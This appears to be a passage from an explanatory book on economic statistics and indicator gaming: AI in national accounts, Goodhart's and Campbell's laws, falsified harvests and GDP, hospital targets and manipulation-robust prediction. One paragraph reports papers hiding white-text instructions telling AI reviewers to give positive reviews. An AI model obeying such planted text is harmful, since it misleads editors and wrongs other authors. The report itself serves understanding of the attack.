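The examiner also has to know what the system is trying to achieve. *Math for AI safety* explains that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. If a system cuts places on a training course, its model may assign the course a low value, or its goal may be a smaller budget.

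Examiners can ask only about conditions they can describe. If the system sorts job-seekers by patterns that have no name, the recovered model will not include them. *Math for AI safety* leaves open whether people can always translate between the variables of two models that make identical predictions.

Officials who supervise the system are regulators too, and they can also correct errors or anticipate causes. If the system underpays a family, they can refund the money when the family complains, without knowing why it was underpaid. But if the system closes training colleges because of a wrong forecast, the teachers will have left before officials can see the mistake in the results. To prevent the closures, officials would need either their own model of the labour market or some way to predict what the system will do.

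## National accounts and what they miss under automation

Officials who need a picture of the whole economy usually start from the national accounts, a set of linked tables showing what a country produces, earns and spends. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a country's production over a quarter or a year. Finance ministries use it to forecast tax revenue, and central banks use it when they set interest rates. In Stafford Beer's terms, GDP is a drastic attenuator, because it converts surgery, steel and haircuts to money values and adds them up.

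### Three routes to one number

Statisticians first have to decide what counts as production, a line called the production boundary. They count all goods, including food that farmers grow to eat themselves, and nearly all services that people or organisations supply to others, including free state schooling. They also count the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, but not the cooking, cleaning and childcare that members of a household do for one another without pay.

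Adding up every sale would count the same things several times. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 30, the miller sells flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells bread to households for 100. Sales come to 180, but households have only 100 worth of bread. Statisticians therefore add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms and used up. The farmer, miller and baker add 30, 20 and 50, for a total of 100.

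Income gives the same total, because whatever a firm doesn't pay to its suppliers goes to its workers, its owners or the tax office. If wages in the three businesses come to 65, the remaining 35 is profit. The third route is to add up spending on finished products, here 100 on bread. For a whole country the formula is

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*

where *C* is household consumption, *I* investment, *G* government consumption, *X* exports and *M* imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms include goods made abroad.

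The three routes draw on partly separate records, so comparing their totals can reveal errors. If the baker hides 10 of his sales, value added and income both come to 90, while households still report spending 100. Statisticians can see from the gap that something is wrong, but not where. Jeremy Nalewaik, an economist at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), argued in 2010 that the income figures had shown the 2007–09 downturn better than the spending figures. But comparing the totals can't reveal an omission that all three routes share, such as unpaid cooking.

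### What Kuznets, Meade and Stone wanted to know

During the Great Depression, American officials had only scattered figures, such as share prices and freight loadings, to judge how far the economy had fallen. The Senate asked for better ones, and in 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets reported that national income had roughly halved between 1929 and 1932. In Britain, John Maynard Keynes wanted to know how much the government could spend on the war before demand exceeded supply and drove up prices. James Meade and Richard Stone built a balanced set of accounts there in 1940–41.

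Kuznets warned in the same 1934 report that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its income, because the total doesn't show how income is shared or how unpleasant it was to earn. He later argued for leaving out arms because they did not make anyone better off. The American government counted them in full because in wartime it wanted to know how much the economy could produce. American governments still use much the same figure to judge whether people are prospering. Today's national accounts contain far more than one total. ONS's *Overview of the Blue Book* (2025) describes the British accounts, which date from 1952.

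### What statisticians leave out or struggle to value

The largest omission is unpaid household work. The ONS valued it at £1.24 trillion for 2016, equivalent to about 63% of British GDP. If a parent takes a job and pays a nursery to look after the children, GDP rises by both the parent's pay and the nursery's value added, even though the parent was already providing the childcare unpaid.

Free digital services cause a similar problem. A search engine funded by advertising counts toward GDP mainly through the prices of the goods and services it advertises, and its users pay nothing for statisticians to record. AI companies also give away a good deal of their service.

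Quality change affects real GDP, which is output valued at constant prices. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians should treat part of the improvement as a price cut, but they often make such adjustments too late. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites an estimate that American statisticians overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

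AI is improving much faster. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of test performance and found that the price per token, a fragment of a word, fell by about 97% a year. Newer models write longer answers, so the price of a given result fell less, by about 94% a year. But a better test score may be worth little to someone who only wants an email tidied up. Meanwhile, the machines that run these models have become more expensive. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that American computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

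Firms also build up assets they never sell, which economists call own-account intangibles. A supermarket's shopping records may be worth more than its delivery vans. According to *Data investment in the UK, 2024*, a British government publication, the national accounts include software, databases and research but leave out raw data, industrial designs and organisational practices.

### The 2025 System of National Accounts

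Countries follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), so that their figures are comparable. The UN Economic and Social Council approved the latest revision, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote in June 2025, and countries aim to apply it around 2029–30.

The 2008 rules counted a database as an asset but not the information in it (Singh 2025). The new rules count both. Suppose the supermarket pays staff £5 million to compile shopping records that it will use for years. Statisticians used to treat those wages only as a cost of selling groceries. Now they will also record a £5 million investment, which raises GDP by that amount.

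In an experimental calculation for the United States, *Toward Economics Statistics On* found that counting such data raised average growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* found that it also raised the contribution of information technology assets to growth by about a third.

Nobody buys the supermarket's records, so statisticians have to value them by what they cost to produce, which is mostly wages. This method will work badly under automation. If software compiles the same records for £1 million instead of £5 million, measured investment falls by four-fifths, unless statisticians also record that compiling data has become cheaper.

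ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* notes that the 2008 rules covered software and research but did not explicitly mention AI. The 2025 rules treat AI as a kind of software that countries should show separately. This will help identify investment in AI systems, but it will help much less with identifying the work those systems do inside other firms. The UN outline of the new digital chapter calls for information on the value of free digital services, without any change to the definition of GDP.

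### A bookkeeping firm switches to AI

Suppose households pay a firm 100 a year for bookkeeping. The firm pays 60 in wages and keeps 40 as profit. It then replaces all its bookkeepers with an AI service costing 10, and competition makes it cut its price to 50. To keep the sums simple, neither the firm nor the AI supplier buys anything else.

| | Before | AI from a domestic supplier | Imported AI |
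|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Imports | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Nominal GDP | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Real GDP if the price index halves | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Real GDP if the price index stays the same | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Bookkeepers' wages | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Bookkeeping firm's profit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Domestic AI supplier's income | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With a domestic supplier, nominal GDP falls by 50. To find real GDP, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If they record the same service at half the price, the index falls from 1 to 0.5, and real output is still 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100. But if they treat AI bookkeeping as a new product and track its price only from its first month on sale, the index excludes the price drop from 100 to 50, and real output appears to have halved. If the AI makes more mistakes than the bookkeepers did, the correct figure is between 50 and 100.

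If the AI service is imported, domestic value added is only 40. At the old prices, households still receive bookkeeping worth 100, but 10 of that is now imported (assuming the AI service would also have cost 10 then), so real GDP is 90.

The bookkeepers' wages fall from 60 to nothing in every case. A domestic AI supplier may pay some wages out of its 10, but a foreign one pays none in the country. Of the 60 that the bookkeepers lose, 50 goes to households through the lower price and 10 to the AI supplier, while the firm's profit stays the same. A minister who watches only real GDP could see either no change or a collapse, depending on how statisticians handle one price. Comparing the three routes wouldn't help him check the price index, because all three give the same nominal GDP. He would have to look at the income figures to see that the share of wages has fallen from 60% to zero.

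This is only the first effect. If households spend the saved 50 on restaurant meals, and restaurants have staff available, nominal GDP returns to 100. Measured at the old prices, real GDP rises to 150, because people now get the meals as well as the bookkeeping. If restaurants spend half of this money on wages, workers as a group recover 25 of the 60, though not necessarily the same workers.

Households might instead drop the firm and do their own books with a free chatbot. The 100 then disappears from GDP, along with the 60 in wages and the 40 in profit. A better price index wouldn't restore any of it, because unpaid work at home is outside the production boundary.

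### How much AI has added to measured growth

So far, AI has affected growth figures mostly through spending on building and equipping data centres. When an American company buys a server from Mexico for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by that amount, so GDP does not change. Imports don't themselves reduce GDP, but anyone who counts the investment and doesn't subtract the imports will credit the American economy with Mexican and Taiwanese production.

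Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, subtracted imports from technology investment's contribution to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, computer investment grew at an annual rate of 104%, and imports of computers and related equipment at 236%. Technology investment seemed to contribute more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth that quarter, but only about 0.3 after the subtraction. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. On average, it made up about 20% of growth. Carpinelli and colleagues cite another calculation, for the first half of the year, in which the share would have been 70% without subtracting imports.

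Others reached very different figures for the same year. Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero", Gizmodo reported. A White House paper put it at 1.3% of GDP in the first half of the year, according to AI News (2026).

Estimates can differ this much because the accounts have no line for AI. In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, which includes ordinary office computers and power lines to factories. The accounts also don't separate imported equipment that firms install from goods that consumers buy, so the three economists had to estimate the split. Epoch AI, a research group, instead extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes everything above it to AI. This method assumes that nothing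 else would have changed the trend.

Reports on the Federal Reserve note differ on how much AI-related spending, adjusted for imports, contributed to growth in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps because of revisions. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives 0.63 percentage points of the 1.6% growth, while the news site Harici gives 0.73 points of 2.1%. Both figures amount to more than a third of growth.

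By the third quarter that had changed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, first put annualised growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% a month later in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that, in the revised figures, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The direct effect of AI spending on growth was thus close to zero, even though the spending was very heavy that quarter.

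Subtracting imports can also understate what AI contributes. An American company that designs chips and has them made in Taiwan earns profits that statisticians may not fully record as American exports. But even if statisticians subtracted imports perfectly, they would not know how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Baker argues that data centres have drawn construction workers away from other projects, and notes that investment in other buildings has been falling since the start of 2025.

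Once a data centre is running, national accounts classify its services by who buys them and for what purpose. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre counts as an export. Computing that a company buys to train a new model counts as investment if the company records the cost as research. But an AI service bought by a car maker or the bookkeeping firm is an intermediate input, so it never appears directly when GDP is measured by spending. Carpinelli and colleagues expected sales to final users to add about as much to GDP as the investment had. They had no data on the split between final and intermediate users, but assumed that a large share of services went to final users.

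Benefits to firms that use AI should eventually appear as higher productivity, or output per hour worked. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found only small economy-wide effects on productivity. They thought the recent improvement probably had causes that predate generative AI, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

Measured investment can depend heavily on definitions. In 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) widened its measure of digital infrastructure to include data-centre buildings, hardware, network software and radio spectrum permits. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* (2026) reports that the figure for 2025 rose from £3.6 billion to £11.2 billion, almost entirely because of the reclassification. The ONS still can't identify investment in data centres separately.

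### An AI share of GDP

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They worry that people could lose influence over the economy while GDP keeps growing, so that the usual figures would not show the loss. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, and they want an early sign if AI begins to replace labour.

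An AI system has no income of its own, so its share of the economy is hard to measure. In the bookkeeping example with a domestic supplier, the supplier earns 10 out of a GDP of 50, which suggests an AI share of 20%, but 100% is just as defensible because AI does all the bookkeeping. If the service is imported, the share of domestic income going to AI suppliers is zero, even though the same machines do the same work.

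A share based on payments can also fall even as people depend more on AI. Suppose the supplier later cuts its charge from 10 to 1 and the firm passes on the saving, so households pay 41 instead of 50. The supplier's share drops to about 2%, but the firm needs AI as much as before. Korinek and McKelvey describe a similar pattern in semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed modest for decades while their performance rose enormously.

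Korinek and McKelvey's own proposal is to treat all the data centres and AI laboratories in the United States as if they stood on an island that trades with the human economy. "AI GDP" is what the island produces, minus the electricity and labour it brings in. For 2025 they estimated, in billions of dollars:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing used to develop models | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
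| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

This is less than 1% of US GDP, and about equal to the revenue of the scheduled airlines. The estimate rests on Korinek and McKelvey's rough assumptions that half of all computing goes into developing models and that companies sell AI services for one and a half times what the computing costs. Because they start from computing rather than sales, they capture free use that other measures miss. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, but wrote the paper in other roles.

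The figure for real growth needs more caution. In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,600%, to $31 trillion in 2023 prices, about as much as the entire US economy produces. Nobody would have bought that much AI output at 2023 prices, so the figure is some indication of technical capacity but a very poor measure of AI's weight in the economy.

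A current-dollar figure would still be useful to a finance ministry that wanted to tax AI companies or forecast their profits. The share of income going to wages is a better warning that people are losing economic influence, because in the bookkeeping example it falls to zero wherever the AI comes from and whatever it costs. But the wage share would not show who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. This would require entirely new surveys.

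Statistical agencies are starting by measuring the size of the AI industry. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), at BEA, set out a satellite account for AI production, a separate set of tables that regroups existing activity without altering GDP. BEA (2026) promised experimental estimates of the American AI economy before the end of the year, and the ONS is developing a similar account.

### Usage data that AI companies hold

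AI companies can observe the tasks people give to their models, which no national account records. For the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used its model Claude to match millions of conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Soto and colleagues cite the index as evidence that use is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. Its data are much more detailed than occupation codes and cover free as well as paid use.

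Such data could have revealed the change in bookkeeping early, because a rise in requests to reconcile accounts would be visible long before the annual national accounts were published. But the same request might come from a bookkeeper working faster, a firm that has dismissed its bookkeepers or a household that used to pay for the service, and the conversation often doesn't show which. Researchers at OpenAI and their academic colleagues found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer users were unrelated to paid work. Much of what the companies can see may therefore lie outside GDP.

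Each company also sees only its own customers, who are not a random sample. It chooses what to publish and which categories to use, and it has a commercial interest in how useful its product appears. Outsiders can't check the classification against the conversations, which are private for good reason. The ONS, by contrast, can legally compel a firm to answer a business survey and must publish its methods.

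A statistical agency could ask AI companies for totals by industry and region, without collecting the conversations themselves, and compare those totals with its own surveys of firms. It could start with simpler questions, such as how much computing goes to developing models and how much to running them. Korinek and McKelvey had to rely on anecdotal evidence for this split, but the companies could supply the figure from their own records.

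## What happens to indicators once they are used for control

An AI company has little to gain by lying to a statistical agency about how much of its computing goes to developing models and how much to running them. If the government taxed only the computing used for development, the company could save money by reporting some of it as computing used to run models. An indicator, which is a measured quantity that people use to stand for something they don't measure directly, can work well for years and then become misleading soon after officials attach rewards or penalties to it.

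### Two laws from the 1970s

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, the total of cash and bank deposits. Economists define that total in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had tracked national income most closely until then. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns were worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

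Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant the law as a humorous throwaway line and had only limited evidence for it. He adds that the oil shock and high inflation would have disturbed some of the relationships anyway. The law also has firmer versions. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes one in which the regularity "will collapse", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

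Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a related conclusion in the same decade. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell regarded the corruption of the indicator and the corruption of the social processes as two laws.

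He took an example of both from American police departments, whose superiors judged them by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. The clearance rate went up, and the courts gave shorter sentences to people who confessed to more crimes.

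Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between statistics, which can break down without any dishonesty. Savers who move money between accounts because interest rates have changed may alter the money supply without meaning to mislead anybody. Campbell, by contrast, was writing about people with a stake in the figure. One of his two laws can also hold without the other. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in Indonesia, where the government added a question about flat-screen televisions, in randomly chosen provinces, to a census that it used to decide who got aid. Households in those provinces later reported 16% fewer flat-screen televisions in a separate survey, but television sales did not change, so the question distorted what people reported without affecting what they bought.

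### Ten hours of effort

Suppose a government unit has 10 hours to divide between useful work and display work. Useful work helps the public, while display work, such as tidying records for inspectors, only raises the unit's score. The score equals the hours of useful work plus twice the hours of display work.

| | Useful work | Display work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10 | 0 | 10 |
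| Reward for a high score | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Reward, 14 hours worked, at most 3 of display | 11 | 3 | 17 |

When the score carries no reward, the unit has no reason to do display work, so its score of 10 exactly measures its useful work. Once the government rewards the score, the unit can double it while doing no useful work. An official who sees only the score would conclude that performance had doubled.

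This is a failure of observability. The people being measured influence the score, whereas a sensor on a beam gives the same reading whatever the engineer plans to do with it. A score of 20 might mean 20 useful hours, 10 hours of display or a mixture of the two. The officials have one equation with two unknowns, as they did when they knew a district's total wealth but not its split between herds and buildings. If they knew that the unit worked exactly 10 hours, they could subtract the score from 20 to find its useful hours, and a higher score would mean less useful work.

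Rewards need not have this result. If an hour of display added only half a point, the unit would get its best score by doing useful work. A reward may also make people work harder. In the last row of the table, the unit works 14 hours but can find only 3 hours of display to do. Useful work rises by 10% while the score rises by 70%, so the improvement is real but the indicator greatly overstates it.

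### Four ways an indicator can fail

Deliberate gaming is only one way an indicator can stop tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose a hospital's yearly score is its true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A hospital that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points above average in true quality. A ministry that puts that hospital's managers in charge of other hospitals will probably be disappointed, though nobody has cheated or reacted to the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Statisticians can allow for it by shrinking extreme scores towards the average, in this example by half.

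A relationship may also hold only within the range where people have observed it. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials told farmers to plant crops much closer together. More seedlings give more grain up to a point, but at extreme densities they compete for light and nutrients, and many fail. A small trial plot at the new density would have revealed the problem.

Officials can go wrong by acting on something that correlates with the outcome they want but does not cause it. Children in homes with many books tend to read better, partly because educated parents buy books. If a ministry sends fifty books to every home, the number of books will no longer show which parents are educated, and reading may hardly improve. Even officials who understand the causes can weaken a relationship by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who puts so many windmills in a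 windy area that they slow the wind.

In deliberate gaming, the people being measured manipulate an indicator to serve their own goals. The most famous example is a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. There is better evidence from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes and then manipulated it. Research cited by Björkegren and colleagues found that this manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

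People who game an indicator can exploit the other mechanisms too. For example, a tutoring firm paid for raising test scores can admit only the pupils who did worst on the first test. Some of them were just unlucky that day and will do better next time without any tutoring.

### Harvests that existed on paper

Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 with enormous grain targets, and it treated doubt as disloyalty. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, but later official statistics put it at about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. The state collected roughly 40% of it, up from 25% in 1957, although it sold some back to villages. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

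*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), by James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen, examines the effect of career incentives by comparing provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. Excess grain collection was about 3% higher under the alternates, and more people died. This supports the idea that ambition made officials take too much, though ambitious leaders may also have differed in other ways.

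False reports were only part of the cause of China's Great Famine. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that in 1959 death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person. They blame a grain collection system that set quotas from past harvests and couldn't adjust quickly when a local crop failed. Under such a system, officials using honest but late figures could also have taken grain that people needed to survive.

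### Growth figures and the careers that depend on them

After Mao, the Chinese Communist Party judged local leaders largely by economic growth. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace reasoned that these leaders would inflate the figure their superiors watched, but not related figures that drew less attention. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), he compared provincial GDP growth with growth in electricity use. The gap widened in years when a province's leadership changed, when a good figure could most affect careers. A shift from factories to services would also make GDP grow faster than electricity use, but there is no obvious reason for such shifts to coincide with changes of leadership.

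China's central government knew that provinces exaggerated their GDP. For years the provincial figures added up to more than the national total, because the National Bureau of Statistics had marked them down. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song, puts the correction at about 5% of GDP on average since the mid-2000s. They recalculated output from value-added tax records, since firms are unlikely to pay tax on sales they haven't made. The bureau's corrections seemed roughly right until 2007, but local exaggeration then grew and the corrections did not keep up.

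In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared countries' reported GDP growth with satellite measurements of their light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. Using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, he found that the same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

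Martínez checked many ways in which autocracies might turn growth into light differently, such as by building more factories and fewer street lamps, and they did not explain the gap. More persuasive evidence of exaggeration is that, among poor countries, the gap appeared only after they had become too rich for certain kinds of development aid. Until then, a high figure could have lost them that aid. But we can't tell from night lights who exaggerated, because the gap would be the same whether a dictator deceived the public or his own officials deceived him.

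### Hospital targets that partly worked

From 2001 to 2005 the English government published ratings of zero to three stars for hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, 5.3% did, even though more people were coming in.

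Some of the improvement came from gaming the targets. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of treating them in time, because the measured wait began only when patients entered the hospital. One eye hospital met its target for new appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Auditors had earlier found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

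Later research suggests that patients also gained. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not have the same system of published ratings and sanctions. Waits for planned treatment fell more in England, and they found no sign that patients left hospital in worse health or that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work. They could check only the outcomes in their data, and harm can occur outside those, as it did at the eye hospital.

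In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied patients whose treatment was sped up by the four-hour limit. Unusually many patients left the emergency department just before the limit. The economists estimated how long these patients would have waited without it by extending the pattern among patients whose waits were well away from the limit. The target shortened the wait by 19 minutes and reduced deaths by 14% among the patients affected. It also led doctors to admit more people to wards, some perhaps mainly to meet the target. Waiting time was a fairly good target because most ways to reduce it involved treating people sooner.

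### Audits, second opinions and separate measures

If a false report gains an official £100, and being caught means losing that £100 and paying a £900 penalty, lying loses him money on average when the chance of being caught is above 10%. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages, and engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. The higher chance of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by 8 percentage points. Audits work best against lies about things an auditor can still check. An auditor could have discovered the altered waiting lists, but one who checked only the eye hospital's figures for new appointments would have found them accurate.

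Adding indicators can expose effort that has moved elsewhere. Suppose the government surveys the public about the unit with 10 hours of effort, and an hour of display adds only half a point to the survey result. A unit that does nothing but display will score 20 on the old indicator and 5 on the survey. Officials now have two independent equations:

useful + 2 × display = 20

useful + 0.5 × display = 5

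Subtracting one from the other gives 10 hours of display and no useful work. But if the government rewards the sum of the two scores, display earns 25 points and useful work only 20. The unit will prefer useful work only if the survey counts for more than twice as much as the old score. Combining several indicators into one index can therefore waste the information the government collected them for. If the unit discovers a new kind of display, the officials will have three unknowns and need a third indicator.

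Another approach is to attach no rewards or penalties to some measurements. In the 1990s Texas held schools to account for results on a state test, while a sample of pupils also took a national test that had no consequences for their schools. Stephen Klein and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2000 that gains on the state test were generally several times larger than those on the national one. Officials could use the national test to estimate how much of the reported progress was real, but only as long as they did not reward schools for their results on it.

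An indicator's accuracy also depends on who pays the person measuring it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates when the true share was 59%. In a randomised experiment, other auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and inspectors repeated some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

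China took control of air-quality readings away from local officials by automating the monitors. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported concentrations of coarse particles immediately rose by 35%. But people still had access to the automatic monitors, and in 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers to filter the air. A court later jailed them.

### Predicting how people will game a formula

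Governments and lenders increasingly rely on formulas fitted by computer to data on people's behaviour. Kenyan lenders, for instance, use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. If applicants learn that the formula favours people who make many calls, they can make more calls. Lenders usually respond by keeping the formula secret and refitting it from time to time. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried to predict how people would react, and tested their method on about 1,500 people in Kenya.

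Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the researchers paid them to change one behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to learn how hard that behaviour was to fake. People could change the number of texts they sent very easily, but not the number of people they called during working hours.

The researchers assumed that the cost of faking rises with the square of the change. If each text changes the payment by *β* cents, and changing the number of texts by *k* costs ½*ck*² cents, a person gains most by changing the number by *β* ÷ *c*. The measured *c* for outgoing texts was 0.035. A standard formula for identifying high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text, so people would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The adjusted formula deducted only 0.107 cents, which would reduce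 the expected change to about three texts.

The researchers could correct for the faking if everybody sent exactly 11 fewer texts, but some people can fake more easily than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. A low number of texts might therefore indicate either a high income or skill at gaming the app, and the two groups are hard to separate. Björkegren and colleagues found that much of the benefit of their method came from allowing for these differences.

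The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only the offer, and others also saw the formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the study's online appendix, gives an example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus another 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

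With secret standard formulas, the typical error in payments was $3.78. Disclosing the formulas raised it by 23%, to $4.64. With disclosed formulas that accounted for gaming, it was $4.13, 9.3% higher than with the secret standard formulas. Across all the characteristics tested, there is good evidence that these formulas outperform the standard ones when both are disclosed, but for income alone the advantage could easily be due to chance.

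The method reduces the damage that gaming does to a prediction, but people still waste time making calls they don't need. The experiment used simple formulas with at most three behaviours, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. A ministry would also need to know how hard each behaviour is to fake. When the researchers asked people to guess this, the guesses correlated only weakly with the measured difficulty. In simulations, repeatedly retraining the formula instead helped for about four rounds, after which performance began to deteriorate.

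### Writing for a machine that marks

The difficulty of faking an indicator can also change suddenly. Before chatbots, a tailored job application took time to write, so it was some evidence that the applicant was able and interested. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on the online labour platform Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Employers had been willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but stopped doing so after language models made such applications easy to produce. In their model of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

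In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The text was white or too small for a human reader to notice. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by letting AI do their work. The same hidden sentence could win a paper a better review or expose a reviewer's use of AI, depending on who later checked the review.

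Applicants can gain an advantage without hiding anything. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Candidates who wrote their CVs with the same language model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Simple changes to the screening more than halved the models' preference for their own writing. An employer that didn't test for this preference could mistake a candidate's choice of software for merit, and if many employers used the same model, the same candidates would benefit at all of them.

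In 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions (*AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior*, 2025). They were responding to what they thought AI systems value. An agency that keeps its scoring formula secret may therefore still receive distorted answers, which will be harder to correct if it doesn't know what applicants believe about the formula.

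## Reading society from satellite images and phone records

Since about 2015, researchers have used satellite images and phone records to estimate how well off people are in countries where the government doesn't know most people's incomes and the last census may be ten years old. Satellites record what roofs are made of, and phone networks record calls. People don't install a metal roof or call a cousin to influence an assessment, at least until money depends on it.

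### From a few thousand interviews to a whole country

Interviewers first ask a sample of households what they own or how much they spend. Researchers use these answers, known as ground truth, to train and test a predictive model. They then convert satellite images or phone records into numbers called features. For a phone subscriber, these might include how many calls she makes at night, how many different people she calls and which phone masts she uses. The records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. A computer program looks for the combination of features that best predicts wealth in some of the surveyed households, and researchers test the resulting model on the rest. If it predicts well enough, they use it to estimate the wealth of everyone else.

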